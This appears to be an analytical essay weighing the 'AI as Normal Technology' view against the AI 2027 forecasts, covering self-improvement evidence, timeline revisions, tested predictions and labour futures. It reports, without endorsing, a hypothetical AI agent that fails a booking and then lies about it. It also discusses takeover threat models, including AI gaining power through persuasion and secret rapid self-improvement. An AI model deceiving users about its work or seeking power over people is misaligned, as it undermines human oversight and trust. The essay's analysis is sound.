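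He expects early self-improvement to produce AI that is faster and cheaper to run, because a computer can measure both. Creativity is much harder to measure, so a system has no clear signal to train on. He tentatively suggests two things that today's models lack. People seem to build their ideas from a small number of basic concepts, and they can improve their grasp of a problem while working on it, which is why sleeping on it helps.

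Whether AI transforms the economy depends on what firms and governments do after a model's release. A superintelligence would face a similar constraint, since testing a new treatment often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

The four kinds of progress are less separate than Narayanan suggests. An AI system that replaced the world's AI researchers would need their creativity, one of the abilities he says humanlike AI still lacks. At that extreme, the first kind of progress would bring much of the second. AI 2027's argument also only requires each kind to make the next much more likely. Narayanan's distinction works best against the weaker form of self-improvement, and for the last two kinds of progress.

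### What both teams agreed

The joint article in Asterisk grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The article's central point of agreement is that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be normal.

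The two teams could agree on this because strong AGI would, by definition, be at least as good as the best people at switching tasks, learning, adapting and working reliably. Less capable AI can do only some tasks, so people whose tasks it takes over can usually switch to others, and automating one part of AI research leaves another part as the bottleneck. With strong AGI, many of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as unreliable agents and unwritten office rules, would be much lower. Licences and clinical trials would remain, but they cover only part of the economy.

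Given this agreement, the history of electricity can't settle the main dispute. Both teams think the comparison with electricity will fail if strong AGI arrives in 2030, and it may hold for decades if strong AGI takes until 2060. They disagree about whether a company can build strong AGI by training models in a lab. Steve Newman's summary of the debate is aptly titled *Lab vs. Life*. Narayanan and Kapoor say lab training can't produce strong AGI, because they regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. On this view, an AI system becomes a competent claims handler partly by handling claims, and insurers decide how many claims it gets. The AI 2027 authors expect automated research to find ways for AI to learn from far less experience.

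The AI 2027 team added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it became better than people at most jobs long before it could do them all. Both teams also agreed that it would be dangerous for AI to improve itself rapidly in secret, and that nobody should give today's AI systems autonomous control of critical systems.

### Evidence of self-improvement in 2026

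In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, though AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The October finding deserves more weight than an interview remark because it was based on an internal index of AI capability, which had risen steadily.

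METR reached a different result for Anthropic, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic had commissioned METR's report shortly before its stock market debut and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

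Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Treating 80 percent as a share of the exponent gives this result, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, for which the same calculation puts AI's part at 1.2 to 2.4 times. Lifland and colleagues estimated that 1.7 put reality five months ahead of AI 2027. The 1.7 figure covers overall progress, so readers can't compare it directly with the scenario's multipliers for algorithms alone.

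Anthropic also published a chart of how much of its research and development work AI had automated. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend and projected an AI researcher better than any human in late 2027. Narayanan looked at the same chart and saw no sign that an intelligence explosion was close. He thinks the line rising towards 100 percent shows people delegating tasks to AI, while the highest level of automation was still at zero. Even if AI does every task that someone can specify, he expects people will still do the essential but hard-to-describe work between those tasks. He cites software engineering as a precedent, because many companies still needed engineers after AI came to write nearly all their code.

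He also raised what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual researchers get more done while science as a whole slows down. AI could make this worse if everyone consults similar models and gets similar ideas. METR's estimate is some evidence against the paradox at Anthropic, because it measured how fast the models improved. The paradox could still appear later, once the easier improvements run out.

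Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the more basic objection that METR's report covers the automation of AI research but not whether an excellent AI researcher could quickly build AI that excels at everything else. People who expect slow progress usually doubt that second step because it may need data from outside AI research. Tadepalli, who had earlier largely endorsed METR's findings, also suspects that Anthropic sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments.

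The evidence from Anthropic therefore weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 judgement that self-improvement was nowhere close. Their claim about limits outside the lab is still largely untested.

### How the AI 2027 authors' dates moved

The AI 2027 authors moved their forecasts later, then earlier again. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were both 2031. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033. Lifland had already moved his to 2033 that July, partly because of evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*.

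In 2026 the authors began to forecast steps on the way to strong AGI. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this step from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The August update from the AI Futures Project includes a simple model that shows how sensitive such dates are. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and assume that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. The time until an automated coder is then

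T × log₂((u* − 1) / (u₀ − 1)),

where T is the doubling time, u₀ the speed-up today and u* the speed-up that an automated coder would provide. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a doubling time of five months, a present speed-up of 2 and a final one of 20. The result is about 21 months, or May 2028. With 1.04, roughly his lower bound for the present speed-up, it takes about 44 months and the date moves to spring 2030. Employees' own estimates of their speed-up were among his main evidence, and programmers have misjudged this badly before.

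The dates then moved much earlier because of METR's report on Anthropic. The table uses two more milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is AI good enough that a company would prefer it to the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert AI is at least as good as top human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks, which is close to strong AGI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
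|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 | Asterisk |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 | Asterisk |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 | AI Futures Project |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 | Lifland and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, according to all the forecasters | Lifland and colleagues |
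| November 2026 | Top-expert AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |

The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, although the authors urge companies and governments to do so. The team members' estimates of the chance of top-expert AI by the end of 2027 range from 35 to 65 percent, so they disagree about whether it is more likely than not.

The size of the change is a reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even in the team's most aggressive forecast, a 1.7-times speed-up by November had a probability below 4 percent. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Those runs were among the most extreme from a model that had just made a large error, and the team could not firmly explain the error. The team's simpler methods,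 which mostly extend recent trends, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel recalls that he had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities. He now expects superintelligence by 2030.

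Some people hold views between the two camps. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) describes a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20 percent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor have warned that combining the two worldviews can produce an inconsistent mixture, but Erdil's position seems coherent, because someone can expect slow change and still give a fast takeoff a one-in-five chance.

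### Where the two sides talk past each other

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they thought he had misunderstood what their argument depends on. They barely mentioned self-improvement, which he treats as the main question, because they think the important limits are elsewhere. They prefer moderated conversations, and took part in eight to ten in the year before their guide came out.

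The two sides also define AI adoption differently. If every doctor in a hospital consulted a chatbot but none let it prescribe, Alexander would count that as fast adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor would count it as slow.

The two sides are also often talking about different AI systems. Alexander answers predictions about the next few decades by pointing to what a superintelligence could do, which persuades only readers who already expect one within that time. Narayanan and Kapoor answer worries about self-improving AI by listing obstacles that slow down products that comply with the law. Those obstacles are good reasons to expect modest economic growth. They are less reassuring about safety, because a hospital's approval process can delay a medical agent for years without slowing an AI company that lets its own models run its research.

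## Which predictions can already be checked

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a timeline for AI, but they name two tasks, forecasting and persuasion, at which they expect people to keep up with it. They also signed several dated forecasts with the AI 2027 team, whose scenario gives many figures for 2025 and 2026. Most of these predictions concern what AI can do. The normal technology view is mainly about what happens after AI gains those capabilities, so some of the predictions can fail without weakening it much.

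### Forecasting

On geopolitical events such as elections, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI will "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly in teams.

In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). No AI had won it before. The contest was close on 20 August, when a bot called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588 and then two more bots (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

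But the Cup ranks individual entrants, and the winner of a large contest is usually lucky as well as good. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which is a much closer match to the prediction. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5 percent of the time.

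That is a tie, but an imprecise one. The two figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the bots could be six points better or worse than the professionals. The comparison does establish how fast the bots caught up. The professionals led by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Their lead was down to 1.25 points in the spring 2026 round, which Wilson wrote up as *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The best professionals are still ahead. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer round, although professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

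The prediction still holds as worded, since a tie with a trained team isn't meaningful outperformance. Whether it holds through 2027 depends on how accurate forecasting can get. If skilled teams are already close to the limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, the bots should catch up and then stop at about the professionals' level. If the limit is higher, as Scott Alexander thinks, the bots should keep improving. Either view would lead us to expect a tie when the bots catch up, so the summer result doesn't show which is right. Later rounds will need more questions to distinguish a small lead from none.

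Alexander believes the bots are already past that point. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), he reports meeting a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. That would mean multiplying the money almost fivefold every month. Even if the story is true, it may not be typical, because people whose bots lost money are less likely to mention it. A bot can also make money by reacting to news faster than other traders, which doesn't show that it can forecast an election better than a trained team.

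ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters' results from 2024, also suggests a tie. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled forecasters on the benchmark. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports when different groups expected AI to pull ahead on the benchmark. The median member of the public said 2033, the median expert 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028, and even 2028 may prove a little late.

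### Persuasion

The essay makes the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". A study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), came fairly close to testing it. AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

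Neither the debate result nor the donation result exactly fits the prediction's wording. People who change their minds after a debate haven't yet done anything, let alone anything harmful to themselves. The donations are the better test because they cost the donor money, but many donors want to help and are glad afterwards that somebody asked. A stricter experiment would have to get people to do something they later regret, such as handing over a password or taking a bad loan. Researchers can't ethically do that with serious stakes, but they could do it with small sums that they give the participants.

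The study weakens the reasoning more than the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor chose persuasion as a task in which trained people are already near the limit of what anyone can achieve. If an AI system can raise three times as much as professionals, that limit is higher than they thought, at least for donations. They could still argue that self-interest protects people by making them suspicious when they stand to lose something. This is plausible when the loss is obvious, but fraud victims usually believe the deal is good, and a persuader who is better at winning trust has an advantage there too.

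The prediction about persuasion remains unrefuted only because nobody has tested it directly. It now looks less likely to be true than the prediction about forecasting.

### Benchmarks and flights to Paris

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both teams wrote that it was "possible that by 2027 or 2028" AI would saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They defined saturation as a single AI system, without adjustments for each test, outscoring the best human expert in each field on that field's questions.

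The forecast that benchmarks would saturate is well on the way to coming true. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, is one of the benchmarks named in the forecast. The best score in early 2025 was 8 percent, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. This doesn't show which camp is right, because both expect saturation and disagree only about what it would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think these tests are poor measures of real work, whereas AI 2027 treats some of them as important evidence of how close AI research is to automation.

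The two teams also wrote that by the end of 2029 "none of us would be that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. This is hardly a prediction, because someone who wouldn't be surprised by failure might not be surprised by success either. In a more definite footnote, they explain that a travel agent may choose a flight at an inconvenient hour but won't send the customer to London by accident, whereas an AI system might get lost on the website, fail to book anything and then lie about it. The teams were therefore describing the worst cases, which a demonstration can't rule out. OpenAI announced its agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, but showing that it is as dependable as a travel agent would take thousands of bookings.

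The Princeton measurements described earlier, in which agents often failed tasks they had solved before, suggest that AI had not reached that standard by the middle of 2026. The AI 2027 authors thought in 2025 that such flaws would plausibly disappear within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take much longer.

### New science

Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would "not be able to independently discover new science", but AI made such a discovery more than two years before then.

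The clearest case is 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science. A program receives a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and must determine whether any combination of values satisfies them all. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of variables, n, so that doubling n roughly squares the time. This assumption is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-made refutation of it. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

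The following month, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November in a form that a computer can check line by line, and independent checks confirmed it the next day. This is a greater achievement but a weaker example of AI working independently, because Alpöge guided the approach for most of the way. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

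Someone could defend the forecast by saying that mathematics isn't science, or that a truly independent discoverer would also choose the problem. The first defence has some force for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a proof needs no patients or laboratory and a computer can check it, which makes mathematics about as close to chess as research gets. Their argument that medical research has to wait for evidence from people is unaffected. The second defence sets too high a standard, since plenty of human scientists work on problems that somebody else chose.

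The failed forecast counts equally against both teams. They made it while explaining that strong AGI would probably not exist before 2029, and they seem to have assumed that independent discovery would arrive along with the other abilities of a top human expert. But it arrived in systems that still struggle with much more ordinary work. That fits Narayanan's later argument that different kinds of AI progress don't always happen together. It fits less well with his suggestion in the same talk that today's models lack creativity, since finding a new algorithm for 3-SAT arguably requires some.

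### AI 2027's record so far

The AI 2027 team graded its scenario twice in 2026 and expressed the result as a pace. A pace of 100 percent means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 50 percent means they are taking twice as long. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the pace for measurable predictions at about 65 percent, with most of the qualitative ones on schedule.

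The team's worst prediction was for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs. They expected the top score to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. Participants in the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also overestimated the score, expecting 88 percent by the end of the year, when the result was 81. Both groups' revenue forecasts were too low. The scenario put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. The survey's participants underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by half.

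The team had also predicted that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and that they would struggle to attract ordinary users while starting to change how programmers work. This prediction described 2025 well, but it also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

A pace can be turned into dates by stretching the time since the scenario came out:

date = April 2025 + (months from April 2025 to the event in the scenario) / pace.

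In the scenario, the takeoff begins 21 months after publication, at the start of 2027. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and end in superintelligence in mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), events by August were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. Part of the improvement may come from a change in grading, because the team had dropped its older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where it had done worst.

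The scenario's largest error in August was about public opinion. A survey showed no increase in how important people considered AI, though the team wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey. The scenario also had China's government bringing its AI companies together and making computing power a national priority by mid-2026, and the team saw no sign of this. The technical prediction in the same passage was more accurate. It put Chinese models six months behind American ones, and they were about seven months behind. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had the same strengths and weaknesses.

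One prediction for the end of 2026 looks likely to fail badly. The central path of the team's original model had AI succeeding by then 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person about three working weeks, or 120 hours. In October Benjamin Todd, a writer who had published his own AI forecasts, thought the figure was on track to reach about six hours. The early grading had found this measure almost exactly on schedule, but the predicted path curves steeply upwards during 2026, so that result is weak evidence that the later prediction will hold.

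The newest estimate, however, puts AI's speed-up of research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and colleagues made it in November, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted was open to several interpretations. Because outsiders can't see that evidence, they can't check the only result that is ahead of the scenario.

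This is an impressive record for such a specific scenario, particularly as Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, and their median dates were later. But it covers only the years before the takeoff, about which the two teams hardly differ, so a forecaster could be right about 2025 and 2026 and wrong about everything after. Kokotajlo's team wrote early in 2026 that the evidence available by the end of the year probably wouldn't settle whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

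### Capability and its effects

Todd (2026) gives the best overview of how other forecasters did, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted "in six months" tended to take six to 18 months.

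The table orders Todd's comparisons from AI's abilities in tests to its effects on the economy. The survey in the first row covered more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. Todd's own forecasts in the next two rows were higher than most people's.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (researchers' median) | 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
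| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
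| GDP and employment | No large effect by now (most forecasters) | No large effect |

The errors mostly get smaller towards the bottom of the table. Forecasters were wrong by decades about mathematics, underestimated revenue and use by a smaller margin, and were right about the economy as a whole. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027. He was right, though, when he wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while".

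An ordinary economy in 2026 is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's theory implies, but it is weaker support than it seems. AI 2027 also predicted that people would be doing most jobs in early 2029, so the economy so far doesn't favour either forecast. The most striking capabilities are also only weeks or months old, so even a firm that wanted to rebuild itself around a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis would not have done so by December.

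The two rows on revenue and use count slightly against the normal technology view, because they measure what people do with AI and both exceeded expectations. Neither is large enough to matter much yet. Even if American customers had paid the whole $100 billion, it would be about a third of 1 percent of a $30 trillion economy.

The results from mathematics, benchmarks and forecasting bots provide little evidence about the speed of economic change. An insurer, for example, doesn't reorganise its claims department because a model has found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. Narayanan and Kapoor leave "any of the specific impacts" of AI out of their core thesis.

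The results are harder to set aside in the other half of their argument, which is about people staying in control. That half relies on the claim that AI can "blow past human performance" in relatively few real tasks, as it does in chess. Mathematical research now looks like another such task, and fundraising may be one too. Persuasion matters most here, because Kapoor argues that AI can gain power only through people's choices, and a persuasive system could influence those choices. Slow adoption offers little protection against this, because such a system needs to reach only the few people who can give it power.

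## Where slow diffusion ends: full transformation later, or limited change

Decades of slow adoption could lead to two very different futures. In the first, delayed transformation, AI eventually does nearly all cognitive work, and barriers to adoption only postpone this. Ege Erdil expects something like this, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040, according to Patel. In the second, bounded change, people keep some work permanently. This might happen because AI can't do the work much better than they do, because customers want a person, or because the law requires one.

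### Two ceilings with the same early record

Data from the early years can't show whether full transformation or limited change is coming. Suppose AI did 2 percent of all work tasks in 2026 and 4 percent in 2029. These figures are invented, since nobody measures this share directly. A logistic curve, the S-shaped curve used earlier to describe adoption, can pass through both points whether its ceiling is 30 percent of tasks or 100 percent.

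| Year | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2029 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2032 | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| 2035 | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| 2040 | 36.3% | 21.6% |
| 2045 | 65.2% | 27.1% |
| 2050 | 86.0% | 29.1% |

On a logistic curve, the share s grows at the proportional rate r × (1 − s/K), where K is the ceiling and r sets the speed. When s is 2 percent, the term in brackets is 0.98 for the high ceiling and 0.93 for the low one. With a slightly larger r (0.256 instead of 0.238), the low-ceiling curve grows about as fast as the high-ceiling one at that point.

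In 2032 the curves are less than half a percentage point apart. Surveys of working hours are much less precise than that, and in late 2024 they could only place AI's share between 1 and 5 percent. The curves separate clearly in the second half of the 2030s. The curve with the low ceiling rises fastest in 2036, by about 1.9 points a year, and then slows. The other is rising by about 3.5 points a year then and keeps accelerating until 2042.

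A slowdown in the late 2030s wouldn't prove that AI had reached a permanent limit, because a new ability or a change in the law could start another period of growth. Knowing why people still do the remaining work would be more useful. An insurer that keeps a person on disputed claims because its AI agent gets one in 50 wrong will probably stop doing so once the agent improves. But if customers appeal every refusal that comes from a machine, the insurer may keep the person even with a better agent.

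### Limits on what anyone can know

Narayanan's main argument for limits on AI is that many tasks resemble weather forecasting. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he says that these tasks have inherent limits and that "we are pretty much already at those limits."

In a chaotic system like the atmosphere, small errors in measuring today's conditions grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately allows about ten more doublings, which extends a useful forecast by only about 20 days. Extending it by a year would require measurements about 10^55 times more accurate. A more intelligent forecaster can't make up for the missing information.

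The Knight First Amendment Institute essay applies a similar idea to elections, using the term "irreducible error" for the error that comes from randomness in the event itself. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p, the average score is

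p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Better forecasting can't reduce the first term. If a party has a 70 percent chance of winning and a trained team forecasts 60 percent, the team's expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster's expected score would still be 0.21.

But the "true" probability depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose better data could sort elections of this kind into two equal groups, with the party having a 90 percent chance of winning in one and a 50 percent chance in the other. The irreducible error would fall to an average of 0.17, so the new data would improve the score four times as much as perfect judgement would. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better data can lower the limit in this way.

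In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander argues against putting such limits at the human level, partly because of how skill varies with population size. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. Anyone who had seen only the village would have set the limit too low. A reader commented below the essay that records can keep improving and still approach a limit. If one generation of runners takes four seconds off the time for a mile, the next takes off two, and each later generation takes off half as much as the one before, the total improvement will never exceed eight seconds.

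Alexander concedes in a footnote that people understand the limits of forecasting so poorly that humans might already have reached them. Neither side has shown where the limits are.

The argument has a more serious weakness as a case for bounded change, which is that a task can be automated even if there is a limit to how well anyone can do it. If people and AI are equally good at forecasting and AI is much cheaper, firms will use AI. Computers already do most of the calculation behind weather forecasts, even though they can't predict the weather a year ahead. Inherent limits are a good reason to doubt that AI will gain enormous power by predicting events, but they give us little reason to think that people will keep the work.

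### Work that people want people to do

The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities. If AI does every job better than people, and the better worker always gets the job, then AI will also get any new jobs it creates. This challenges Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that human labour need not become superfluous even if AI one day automates every task people do now, because people will move to new tasks.

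The weakest premise is that the better worker always gets the job. theahura allows one exception, for products people value because a human made them, but compares this demand to honeymooners buying hand-carved souvenirs in Bali and calls it a rounding error in the world economy.

That comparison seems too narrow. Many parents would want a person to look after their toddler, and football fans pay to watch people play even though a machine could kick harder. The share of spending that goes to human work could also change a lot. Suppose a household spends $5 of every $100 on work it wants a person to do, and AI makes everything else ten times cheaper. The household could then buy the same things for $14.50, and human work would make up about a third of that. It might spend some of the remaining $85.50 on more human work.

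AI could therefore do nearly all tasks while people still earned a substantial share of income. Whether this would provide enough jobs depends on how strongly customers prefer human workers. A parent who prefers a human tutor today might change their mind if children learned twice as much from an AI tutor.

### Work that the law reserves

Legal limits on AI don't depend on how capable it becomes. A legislature can require a human judge in every custody case, even if AI judges would be fairer. But a later legislature can repeal the rule, and a country that reserves much of its commercial work for people may lose business to one that doesn't.

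A legal requirement can also preserve a job title but little of the work. "AI as Normal Technology" warns that when a person has to approve every AI decision, that person often starts approving them without real review, or the firm loses to a less careful competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer lighter oversight and expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. That reason gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable. If AI eventually made fewer mistakes alone than with human supervision, human control would depend mostly on law and on what customers wanted.

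### Whether the long-range statements fit together

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, and that people will outperform it in many jobs for at least 50 years. These predictions are compatible because the total amount of cognitive work can grow. If it grows tenfold and AI does all the extra work, AI will do 90 percent of the total while people do as much as before. The joint article in Asterisk compares the automation of cognitive tasks to the Industrial Revolution, after which machines did vastly more physical work than the human population.

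Narayanan has said that AI will transform the economy in a couple of decades. That could still leave many people's jobs in place, since electricity transformed factories and many factory jobs remained.

"AI as Normal Technology" claims that nobody can usefully predict what comes after the advanced world it describes. That is hard to reconcile with the 50-year forecast that people will still be better than AI at many jobs in 2075, which assumes that AI won't go far beyond that world before then. That assumption needs its own evidence, and the history of electricity can't provide it, because electric motors never came close to doing everything people can do.

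*AI as Normal Technology* is closer to predicting delayed transformation than limited change. The paper accepts that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and it calls for people to limit what AI may decide. In the keynote, Narayanan acknowledged that keeping people ahead of AI might become impossible in "some distant future", but he thought it was much too early to give up.

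### Chief executives who defer to AI

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is a 2025 conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI. Cotra described a world in which people are chief executives only on paper, because they have to let AI make all their decisions when every competing company does the same. Narayanan replied, "I think we're definitely headed for that world", although he expected it to take decades and wasn't sure it was a safety risk. He compared relying on AI in this way to using the internet, since a company that refused to go online today would not be competitive either.

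The comparison with the internet is weak because the internet transmits a chief executive's instructions without helping to choose them. An AI system whose strategic advice no company could safely ignore would need good judgement about most of what a company does. Such a system might be close to strong AGI, though a company could also rely on many narrower systems, each advising on something like prices or hiring. Either way, the chief executive would be the kind of rubber stamp that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. Even if this happened slowly, it would be hard to say that people remained in control.

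Narayanan told Cotra that a world of companies run entirely by AI was beyond what anyone could meaningfully reason about. In his keynote a year later, he called such a world dystopian. These views are consistent, since he can oppose a future without being able to predict it in detail. His opposition is a reason to try to prevent that future, but not evidence that it won't happen.

"Normal" in "AI as Normal Technology" describes how the change happens. Narayanan and Kapoor say they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and that parts of their framework may eventually need revision. In Asterisk, they agreed that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal, but thought their framework might remain useful if AGI arrived more gradually. The same AI system could then count as abnormal in 2030 and normal in 2070. This use of the word is reasonable for planning the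 next 20 years, but misleading if it suggests that the world at the end will be familiar.

### What a delay changes

Even if AI eventually does nearly all cognitive work, a delay of several decades would make the change much easier to manage. Suppose an occupation loses half its jobs. Spread over 30 years, that is a fall of 2.3 percent a year. If people work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, about 2.5 percent retire each year, so employers could make the whole cut without dismissing anyone. But they would hire almost no beginners, so the loss would fall mostly on young people. Over five years, the same loss is 13 percent a year, and employers would have to dismiss many experienced workers too.

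Pensions are similar. In many countries, contributions from today's wages pay for today's pensions. If pensions cost 6 percent of national income and wages make up 60 percent of it, workers and employers have to contribute 10 percent of wages. If AI halved the share of income that goes to wages, the contribution would have to rise to 20 percent, unless the government taxed something else. Spread over 30 years, the rise would be a third of a percentage point a year. Over three years, it would be more than three points a year, probably while many people were losing their jobs.

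Time also lets people choose their training with better information. A student who enters medical school in 2027 may not finish specialist training until the late 2030s, around when the two curves in the example separate. She must choose a specialty before she can know which future she is in, but a student starting in 2045 would have a much better idea. Legislatures could also learn from one another. One state could let AI decide small claims while others waited for the results, and over 30 years they could repeat this several times with harder cases.

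Cotra doubts that society will have this time. In her conversation with Narayanan, she distinguished the date when AI replaces the last job from the date of its first explosive consequences. Cautious hospitals and law firms can delay the last job's replacement for decades, but people who use AI to cause harm won't wait for permission. She also worries that AI companies will use their best systems mainly to develop better ones, so that the rest of the world notices little until change comes suddenly.

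Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would expect more sudden effects if internal records showed AI companies rapidly letting AI systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large amounts of money. He replied that this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Such records could provide a warning years before any sign appeared in the share of tasks done by AI, but outsiders would see the records only if companies had to disclose them.

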